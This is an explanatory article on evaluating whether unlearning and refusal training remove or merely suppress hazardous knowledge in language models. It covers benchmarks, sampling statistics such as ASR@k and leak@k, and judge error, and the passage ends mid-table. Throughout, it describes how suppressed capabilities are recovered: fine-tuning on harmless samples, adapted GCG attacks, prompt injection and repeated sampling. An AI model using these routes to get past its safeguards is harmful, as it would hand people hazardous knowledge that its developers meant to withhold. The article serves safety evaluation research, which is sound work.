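# Testing whether a harmful capability has been removed from a language model or only suppressed

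## What it means for a capability to be suppressed or removed

Large language models learn some dangerous things from their training text, such as how to modify a virus or break into a computer network. Developers try to keep this material out of a model's answers in two main ways. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Unlearning is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Either method can stop harmful answers in ordinary use, but the knowledge may still be in the model, and finding out whether it is takes different tests.

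Zephyr-7B, a freely downloadable model with seven billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), scores 64.4% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge where blind guessing gives 25%. After treatment with an unlearning method called RMU, it scores 29.9%. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained the unlearned model on ten samples of harmless text that did not contain the tested knowledge, and its score rose to 61.6%. Those samples cannot have taught the model hundreds of answers about dangerous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

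### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule picks one token, the model adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Other rules draw tokens at random, controlled by two settings, temperature and top-p. Temperature (T) makes each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score. Values of T below 1 shift probability towards the leading tokens, and values above 1 shift it towards the others. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, greedy decoding always picks the first.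 A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Top-p with p = 0.8 discards the third token and leaves the other two at 0.67 and 0.33.

Clean sampling means drawing answers from the model as it stands, using the request as written and ordinary decoding settings. The decoding rule still matters, because greedy decoding shows only the model's top choice. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an "illusion of forgetting" in which a model starts to answer wrongly under greedy decoding while giving the correct answer as much probability as before.

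The Zephyr scores avoid part of this problem. Łucki and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and counted the highest as its choice, rather than having it write an answer. This gives a ranking of the options even if the model is inclined to refuse. The 29.9% is therefore the share of questions on which the correct letter had the highest probability, with no changes to the prompt and no further changes to the unlearned model. It describes the model's output only in that condition, and the weights could hold much more knowledge than the score reflects.

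### Safety training and unlearning methods

The Zephyr experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO) for safety training. Each training example contains a request, a preferred reply (here, a refusal) and a rejected reply (the correct answer). Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and measures both against the original model so that the new one does not drift too far. This objective does not require the model to lose the knowledge needed to give the correct answer.

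Unlearning methods start from a forget set, the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the material it should keep. Three of them recur in the literature:

- Gradient difference builds on the loss, the penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the text in front of it. Ordinary training lowers the loss. Gradient difference raises it on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, by minimising −L(forget) + α·L(retain), where α sets how much the retain set counts.
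- Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, keeps only the "rejected" half of DPO. It pushes down the probability of the forget set relative to the original model, with a push that weakens as the probability falls, so it is less likely than plain gradient ascent to wreck the model. (Łucki and colleagues still had to add a retain term, because their first NPO models collapsed.)
- Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it reads. It trains some of the lower layers to turn the activations for hazardous text into a fixed noise vector, and to leave the activations for other text as they were. The resulting model tends to produce gibberish when a hazardous topic comes up.

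These differences in training have little effect on the benchmark score. NPO lowered Zephyr's score to 29.5%, and DPO, which only teaches refusal, lowered it to 27.9%, the lowest of the three methods. DPO's score may be low partly because the rejected replies in its training data began with the correct option letter, which is what the benchmark measures. Whatever the reason, a score near chance is not enough to identify the kind of training that produced it.

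Researchers disagree about what to call these methods. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "unlearning" for methods that match a model retrained without the data. They class gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and DPO as refusal. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, sorts methods by their aim, so it counts gradient ascent as an attempt at removal. It presents suppression as the more pragmatic aim because full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

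### Propensity and capability, facts and skills

A distinction between propensity, what a model tends to say, and capability, what someone can get it to do, underlies the naming dispute. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that most evaluations of unlearning look at outputs and so measure propensity. A model can therefore pass these evaluations if it still holds a fact but never states it unless someone works to extract it.

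A capability is suppressed if it no longer appears in ordinary sampling but someone can still recover it from the model without teaching it again. It is removed if nobody can get more out of the weights than a model that never learned the material could guess or work out. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats removal from the weights and suppression of outputs as different goals, with different methods and possibly different legal consequences. It separates them because nobody can find and delete a particular fact in a model's weights as they could an entry in a database.

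Removal is even harder to establish for a skill than for a fact. A fact such as the year of an event has one short answer, and an evaluator can check whether the model gives it. A practical skill, such as writing working malware or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, draws on general reasoning and many facts, most of them harmless by themselves. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may rebuild a deleted capability by recombining the benign knowledge it kept. Conversely, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, note that a model with a high score on this benchmark may still lack the reasoning needed to turn its knowledge into a weapon. Most tests that try to distinguish suppression from removal deal with facts, so their results may not hold for skills.

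### Two definitions of removal

The older definition compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R what remains of D without F. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so training on R can lead to a whole range of models, some likelier than others. Exact unlearning, in the version Yoon and colleagues set out, takes a model trained on D and produces that same range with the same probabilities. Hardly anyone can achieve this at scale, so most work accepts an approximation, in which the two distributions may differ by no more than a fixed tolerance. One popular version comes from the mathematics of privacy. For any set of possible outcomes S,

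Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, no test can tell the models apart.

Many researchers call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", but it has problems beyond its cost. Defining removal as matching a retrained model leaves open whether to compare weights or behaviour. Comparing behaviour is easier, but Łucki and colleagues object that a model could match the retrained one in all its outputs and still contain the knowledge where an attacker can reach it. The retrained model may also have the unwanted capability itself. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman. It might produce something that looks like Spiderman anyway, because such models generalise beyond their training data, and the definition would count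 this as a perfect success.

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what the weights reveal about the answer to a particular question. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine a second world in which the answer is 1949 and the training data reflect that. Train a model in each world, then apply the same unlearning method to both. If the method truly removes the fact, the two sets of weights should not differ in any predictable way, and someone who inspects one of them should do no better than a coin toss at saying which world it came from. In symbols, Y is the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and the condition is

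I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If two years are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit, and knowing the unlearned weights must not reduce it. The definition only works for answers that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge rules out a founding date a million years ago, for example, and no unlearning method should have to change that.

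A model can satisfy one definition and violate the other. If the founding year also appears in the retain set, a retrained model will know it, which satisfies the first definition but violates the second. A model whose weights have been replaced with random numbers satisfies the second, because it knows nothing, but fails the first. For dangerous knowledge, the second definition seems closer to what a developer wants, provided the developer also checks that the model is still useful. An evaluator can't compute either one directly for a large model. Deeb and Roger approximate their definition with a retraining test, and other researchers use benchmarks.

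### Three benchmarks

WMDP consists of four-option questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To avoid publishing instructions for weapons, Li and colleagues chose questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the truly dangerous knowledge. They also held back 122 especially sensitive biology questions and found that models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is fair evidence that the public questions work as a proxy. But WMDP lacks a never-taught reference, a comparable model trained without the forget set. A model that knows ordinary biology might eliminate some wrong options and beat 25%, so we don't know what a model would score if the hazardous knowledge were really absent.

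TOFU makes such a reference possible by using invented facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, trained models on them, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For each question, they divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct one. They then use a statistical test to compare these ratios in the unlearned model with those in a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors. When only 2 authors had to be forgotten, the test still detected a difference from the reference model for all four methods they tried. TOFU's weakness is that its models learn the facts in a short extra round of training, and knowledge acquired that way may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

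*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores six properties, including whether the model still reproduces passages, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an outsider can detect that it once trained on them. The last of these can catch a method that goes too far. If a model assigns a forgotten passage an abnormally low probability, lower than it assigns to text it never trained on, an outsider can infer that the passage was in its training data. Only one of the eight methods tested avoided severe leakage of this kind.

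### Access, and what a failed attack shows

Benchmarks usually record how a model behaves when it isn't under attack. To look for suppressed knowledge, an evaluator attacks the model. Depending on their access, they can change the prompt, read or alter the activations (the model's internal signals while it runs), or change the weights, as Łucki and colleagues did with their ten samples. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "tampering" for interventions on activations or weights.

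These levels correspond to different attackers. Users of a commercial chatbot control the prompt and, if the company sells fine-tuning, have some control over the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model controls everything. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that most published evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send queries, and that no method it reviewed reliably achieves forgetting equivalent to retraining without the data.

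An attack that brings back the knowledge shows that it can be recovered, while the evaluator learns much less from an attack that fails. Safety depends on the highest score that any possible attack could reach, but an evaluator can only find the highest score among the attacks tried. Testing therefore gives a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour, and that bound may be far below the true maximum. Evaluators cannot close this gap by testing every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, which Che and colleagues note is vastly more than the number of particles in the known universe.

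An attack can fail to recover a capability more because of how the attack was designed than because of the model, as happened in early work on WMDP. Li and colleagues tested CUT, an unlearning method that steers activations as RMU does, against GCG, an automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. On two sample questions, GCG defeated the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which Li and colleagues took as a sign of resilience. GCG also had a reputation for failing against RMU, until Łucki and colleagues adapted it to the way RMU works and recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy.

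Successful attacks also need checking, because the attack itself can supply the answer. If a prompt is tuned to make the model say "B" on one question and B is correct, the result isn't evidence that the model knew the answer. Che and colleagues guard against this by requiring a single attack to work across all questions. Further training poses the same risk, since it may teach the material again. Łucki and colleagues therefore count unlearning as a failure only if someone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge.

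## Why a hundred samples can show what one sample does not

Suppose the first token of a model's answer to a harmful request determines everything that follows. The token begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and a harmful answer with probability 0.1. An evaluator who uses greedy decoding will see the refusal every time, even in a thousand tries. If the evaluator uses random sampling at temperature 1 instead, about one answer in ten will be harmful.

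Other sampling settings hide the harmful answer to different degrees. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts its probability to about 1.2%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes it, because the refusal token alone reaches the 0.9 threshold. The weights are the same under all these settings, so a lower failure rate under one of them is not evidence that the model has lost any of the capability.

An evaluator has to ask the same thing many times to find rare answers. Replacing greedy decoding with a single random sample barely helps. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tested four open models and found harmful content in 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of single random ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

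### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the probability that one answer to a particular request is harmful, with the model and the decoding settings held fixed. One answer is then safe with probability 1 − p. If the answers are independent, k of them are all safe with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of revealing the capability, the chance that at least one does is 1% for one answer, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 98% for 400. The chance rises because there are more answers, and the model is no more likely to reveal the capability on the 400th try than on the first.

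Evaluators usually report this kind of result as an attack success rate at k (ASR@k), which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k answers counts as a success for the attacker. They use this name even when the "attack" is just the original request, sent again.

It is reasonable to assume that answers are independent when an evaluator runs the model locally and starts a fresh conversation for each one. The assumption is less secure for a hosted service. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, points out that answers may share temporary conditions on the provider's servers, which would make error margins based on independence too narrow. Repeats can also differ at temperature 0. Broadwater put about 90 prompts to four models at that setting and found failures in many more risk categories with 100 answers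 per prompt than with three. This could not happen if every repeat gave the same text and the same verdict.

### Why an average rate is not enough

Two models can have the same ASR@1 of 1%, averaged over a large set of requests, but very different results at 100 samples. Suppose every request has p = 1% for the first model, while for the second a tenth of the requests have p = 10% and the rest have p = 0. The first model's ASR@100 is 63%, but the second's is only about 10%, because the other 90% of requests never produce a harmful answer.

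The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, so for a given average p, any variation in p between requests lowers ASR@k. Putting an average failure rate into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on ASR@k, and the true value may be far lower.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark organized by risk category. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of the answers were unsafe. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 7.54% were unsafe. Although this average barely changed, the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554, so the average alone would not show what the extra sampling found.

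If every prompt had the same 7.5% failure rate, practically all of them would have failed at least once in 150 tries, but only 27% did. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the average failure rate stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. That was 5% of prompts, compared with the roughly 61% that a uniform rate would have predicted.

The same pattern appears in attacks on a much stronger model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. So some targets were much harder to break than others, although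 we can't tell from these figures whether a target that survived 100 attempts would survive 1,000.

Small changes in wording also shift p. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. The paraphrases often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. Even a precise estimate of p therefore applies only to one wording, and a user with the same goal may well type a different one.

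### Estimating ASR@k from a fixed set of answers

Evaluators rarely know p, so they have to estimate ASR@k from counts. Suppose one request gets n answers and c of them are harmful. The obvious method is to take c/n as the failure rate and put it in the formula. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who faced the same problem when measuring how often a model writes a working program in k tries, found that this gives consistently low results. They use

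1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

instead, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Take n = 200, c = 4 and k = 50. Imagine drawing 50 of the 200 answers at random, without putting any back. The draw misses all four harmful answers only if they are all among the 150 answers left behind. The chance of that is

150/200 × 149/199 × 148/198 × 147/197 ≈ 0.31,

so the estimate is about 0.69. The obvious method gives 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64.

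The method is unbiased because any 50 of the 200 answers are 50 independent answers from the model, and the formula averages over every possible choice of 50. The simpler calculation amounts to drawing with replacement, so it can include the same answer twice, which leaves fewer chances to find a failure. Chen and colleagues found that its error had not fully disappeared even when n was more than five times k.

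*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that the estimator needs the n answers to be independent draws and n to be reasonably large compared with k. If n equals k, the estimate for a request is unbiased but very noisy, because it can only be 0 or 1. If k is larger than n, the formula does not apply, and the evaluator has to extrapolate. The formula also works only for yes-or-no outcomes. A counterpart called leak@k covers graded answers to questions about forgotten material.

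For a whole benchmark, the evaluator should apply the formula to each request separately and average the results. Pooling all the answers first would treat every request as having the same p, which is the mistake described above.

### What a clean result allows

If 100 answers to a request are all safe, the estimate of ASR@k is zero for every k up to 100. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. To find out how far above, look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

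(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 2.95%.

If a model gives no harmful answers in 100 samples, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of harmful answers is about 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 100 would happen less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound after n clean samples is close to 3/n. A model right at the bound would produce at least one harmful answer in 95% of batches of 100, so the next batch could easily contain some.

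| Clean answers to one request | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| about 30,000 | 0.01% |

The top two rows describe how most benchmarks work, and their results are consistent with almost any rate of unsafe answers. Broadwater and Broadwater found that 790 of the 4,923 AIRBench prompts for which Qwen had given five safe answers, or 16%, produced at least one unsafe answer in the longer run. For seven other prompts, Qwen gave at least one unsafe answer in five tries but none in 150.

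The bound applies to a single request. If 300 requests all had a true failure rate of 3%, about 14 of them would still show no failures in 100 answers, so an evaluator can't conclude that the requests with no failures are safe. Pooling answers across requests gives a tighter bound, but only on the average failure rate. If 50 requests get 100 answers each and all 5,000 are safe, that average is below 0.06% with 95% confidence, although one of the requests could have a much higher rate.

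Some uses require far lower rates than any of these. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which would produce one harmful output a day on average. Confirming a rate that low for one request by plain sampling would take about three million answers, none of them harmful.

An evaluator with a limited budget can choose which prompts to sample more. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the text of the prompts and the results of the first five answers, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the failures that only the longer run revealed. Picking prompts that resembled ones already known to fail worked almost as well. Ranking prompts makes the search more efficient, but most of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth.

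### Fifty unchanged requests, a hundred answers each

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the University of Oldenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, shows the effect of repeating a request unchanged. The researchers sent each of 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times, without rephrasing, translating or disguising them. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

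Three evaluators judged the answers. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each answer a risk score and counts it as a success if the score is above 0.5. The third and strictest evaluator is another language model, Qwen3-30B, following the instructions of a benchmark called StrongREJECT. It scores a refusal as zero. It gives any other answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is, and counts the answer as a success if the ratings add up to at least 7.

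With one answer per request, all three methods gave 0%. With 100 answers, the results were:

| Method | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual inspection | about 42% |

The 100% figure is nearly meaningless, because it shows only that every request produced at least one answer without a stock refusal phrase, and some of these answers were incoherent text with a few words from the request. The 50% figure deserves more attention, because the manual check gave a similar rate and confirmed most of the cases counted as successes.

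The 0% and 50% results are consistent. If every request had the same p, a value of about 0.7% would give 50% after 100 tries. At that rate, a test with one answer for each of the 50 requests would give 0% about 70% of the time. The requests surely differ in p, so 0.7% is not an estimate, but it shows how small the underlying rate can be.

The evidence has weak points. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once, on one small model from 2023, and did not validate the Qwen3 evaluator against independent labels. Its instructions were to give the higher score when in doubt, which makes false alarms more likely. One author did the manual inspection using personal judgement. It is also unclear whether the evaluator scored all 100 answers to each request or only one that the classifier had picked out, which affects how many chances it had to make a mistake.

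Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may suppress harmful answers "probabilistically", making them rare without ruling them out. They say that their results do not directly show which knowledge remains in the weights. That seems right, because a model can give a specific-sounding answer instead of refusing and still be wrong.

### Results on newer models

Models released after Llama 2 behave the same way. Angell and colleagues sent the 313 requests in StrongREJECT to five safety-trained models, again without changing the wording. They compared one greedy answer with 10,000 samples at temperature 1, and counted an answer as harmful if a classifier trained for the benchmark gave it at least 0.75 out of 1.

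| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changes which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looks safer than Qwen2.5-7B when each request is sampled only a few times, but less safe beyond about 1,000 samples. Beyer and colleagues found a similar reversal under attack, where Gemma 3 1B looked more robust than Llama 3.1 8B at one sample but less robust at 50. A ranking based on single answers may not hold for a model with millions of users.

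Beyer and colleagues also tested 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark without any attack. At temperature 1, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 12% of them with one sample, 31% with ten, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. They also tested a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce nonsense in place of harmful text. The defence helped a great deal, but the model still gave at least one harmful answer to 1% of the requests with one sample and 13% with 1,000.

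Studies disagree about how many samples are enough. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concludes that a moderate number often reveals most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice, with diminishing returns after that. Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate stabilise after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Samples of this size are enough to measure an average but too small to find every request that can fail, since the lists of failing requests in the AIRBench and StrongREJECT experiments kept growing long after 50 samples. An evaluator who wants to know whether a capability is still in the model needs a test that looks for every such request.

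These plain-request tests used only small and medium-sized models, none close to the current frontier. The results show that many safety-trained models of this size give harmful answers on rare occasions, but they do not give a rate for the largest commercial systems.

### False alarms add up too

Nobody can read 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, so an automated judge has to do it, and its false alarms accumulate by the same formula as the model's harmful answers. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in k harmless answers is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 100 answers per request, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would raise a false alarm on 63% of requests even if the model never produced anything harmful.

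The judge's mistakes matter more when harmful answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 answers, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so its precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, is only about 8%.

The headline results look less secure once evaluator errors are considered. In the Llama 2 experiment, a Qwen3 evaluator that scored every answer and wrongly flagged seven in 1,000 would report success on 50% of requests even if there were no real successes, so the result depends mostly on the manual check. In the experiment with 10,000 samples, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to produce a reported success rate of 63%. Olmo-3-7B's rate of only 17.9% offers some reassurance, because it means the judge wrongly flagged no more than about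 two in 100,000 of that model's answers, if mistakes were equally likely on every request. But the judge may have been less reliable on the other models' answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that it could be a source of error.

Beyer and colleagues tried to correct for false alarms with human labels. Two people graded 400 answers that the StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful. The graders agreed with the classifier on 59% of the flagged greedy answers. They agreed on 54% of the cases most likely to be mistakes, in which the classifier had flagged only one of the sampled answers to a request.

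For single answers, the correction multiplies the success rate by the precision. For k answers, it uses the chance that at least one flagged answer is truly harmful. At 54% precision, that chance is 54% with one flagged answer, 79% with two and 98% with five, as long as the errors are independent. Most of the successful runs had several flagged answers, so the correction hardly changed their success rates. For the prompt-search attack GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate at 50 samples fell from 65% to 62%. The paper reports a drop from 32% to 25% at one sample, but multiplying by the stated precision would give 19%, so its corrected single-sample figures need some caution.

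Beyer and colleagues describe the corrected rates as a conservative lower bound because the correction does not account for harmful answers that the judge missed. But if a judge wrongly flags one answer to a request, it may wrongly flag others for the same reason, and then five flagged answers are hardly better evidence than one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supports this worry. It compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under five kinds of prompting, including plain requests. On a balanced sample, the judges did little better than chance. The sample contained only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so it left out the obvious refusals that judges get right. The finding is therefore about doubtful cases, which decide the result in a test with many samples.

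Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, had the most inflated success rate. In one comparison, its reported rate was the highest of the attacks tested, but its rate after correction for precision was the lowest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting the attack as successful.

Using several judges is a less reliable way to prevent false alarms than having a person read the flagged answers. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if at least four out of five judges call it harmful. This would remove nearly all false alarms if the judges' mistakes were independent, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some types of request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The amount of reading is manageable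 because ASR@k requires only one confirmed harmful answer per request.

Judges also miss some unsafe answers, which makes a clean result weaker evidence. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their judge against 200 human labels and found that it caught 76% of the unsafe answers. If a judge misses a quarter of unsafe answers, the upper bound on their rate after 100 apparently clean answers rises from 3% to about 4%.

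### What a valid count needs

The judge needs a definition of failure as well as a check against human labels. Broadwater compared Gemma 3N E4B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on the same answers under three definitions. When only clearly harmful content counted as failure, Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS. When failures to refuse counted too, the ratio rose to 11.4. When gibberish also counted, it fell to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced much more gibberish than Gemma. A test of whether a capability survives should not count gibberish as failure.

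Evaluators also have to state what a success rate is a percentage of. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 divides successes by attempts, so a request attacked in ten ways counts ten times. ASR@k divides by requests. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a third measure, which counts a prompt as successful only if all k judgements come out harmful. A prompt that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. The stricter measure is useful for judging how dependable an attack is, but one genuine success is enough to show that a model can produce something at all.

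Testers should fix the number of answers in advance and use the same number for everything they compare. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat one based on nested fiction by 64% to 32%, but the rewriting attack had up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack had one. When both had at most five, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could make, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unchanged request the same number of tries as the attack, so that readers can see how much of the success comes from repetition alone.

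Finally, a rate means little without the decoding settings, because a higher temperature can raise or lower it. Beyer and colleagues found that success on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B peaked near temperature 1 and fell sharply above it as the text became incoherent. For GPT-OSS-20B, Broadwater found that the broadest failure rate dropped from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) accounts for this by testing four models on 876 plain harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, and using the same judge to compare models.

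Even a count that meets all these conditions may measure willingness more than knowledge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labelers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. To show that knowledge is still in the weights, the judge must also check that the answer is correct, but a model can give a correct answer by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries.

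## How often unlearned models leak when sampled repeatedly

Questions about forgotten material usually have known answers, so an evaluator can sample a model's answers and check each one for the forgotten fact. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) developed the first formal method for evaluating unlearning this way in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. One of the models they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the answers to their questions. Scholten and colleagues then sampled its answers and calculated a high-confidence upper bound on how often it leaks the answer to each question. The bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

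The 38% is an upper bound and may be far above the true rate, but sampling did produce correct answers that greedy decoding had missed. Scholten and colleagues also drew 1,024 answers to a single TOFU question from several unlearned models. Models with identical greedy scores had very different ranges of sampled answers.

Their measures describe what to expect from one answer, either the chance that it leaks or the average and spread of the scores. They do not show how the risk grows when someone asks the same question 100 times.

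### The most revealing of k answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, proposed a measure for that case. Each answer gets a score S between 0 (reveals nothing) and 1 (reveals everything). Leak@k is the expected value of the highest score among k independent answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)].

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question, with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The estimate of leak@1 is the average score, 0.425. The four answers form six pairs, and the higher scores in these pairs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. The estimate of leak@2 is the average of these higher scores, 0.7.

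Leak@k extends the yes-or-no count behind ASR@k to graded scores. For a given threshold, every answer that reaches it counts as a leak, and the yes-or-no estimator gives the chance of at least one leak in k answers. Leak@k is the average of that chance over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If every score is 0 or 1, every threshold above 0 gives the same count, so leak@k equals ASR@k. With graded scores, leak@k is no longer a probability, and a value of 0.5 could mean that half the questions leak completely or that every question leaks halfway.

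Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers to each question and estimated leak@k for values of k from 1 to 128. They repeated this with temperature and top-p settings between 0 and 1, on three benchmarks:

- For TOFU, they asked Llama 3.2 1B 400 questions about 20 invented authors. A small language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one, and scored it 1 or 0.
- For MUSE-News, they asked Llama 2 7B 100 questions about BBC articles. The score was the share of the correct answer's keywords that appeared in the response.
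- For the biology part of WMDP, they tested Zephyr-7B on multiple-choice questions and also had it answer in its own words, with another language model as judge.

Measured leakage depends on how answers are scored. One fictional author in TOFU writes historical fiction, and a model answered that she "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy". This is wrong, but it shares so many words with the correct sentence that it scored 0.8 out of 1 on a word-overlap measure, compared with 0 on the implication test.

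### Results on TOFU and MUSE-News

The table shows leak@k on TOFU with temperature and top-p both set to 1, so any token can be sampled. The original model was trained on all the authors, and the never-taught reference was trained on all except the 20 that the unlearned models were meant to forget.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
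| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.655 | 0.764 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| Never-taught reference | 0.169 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

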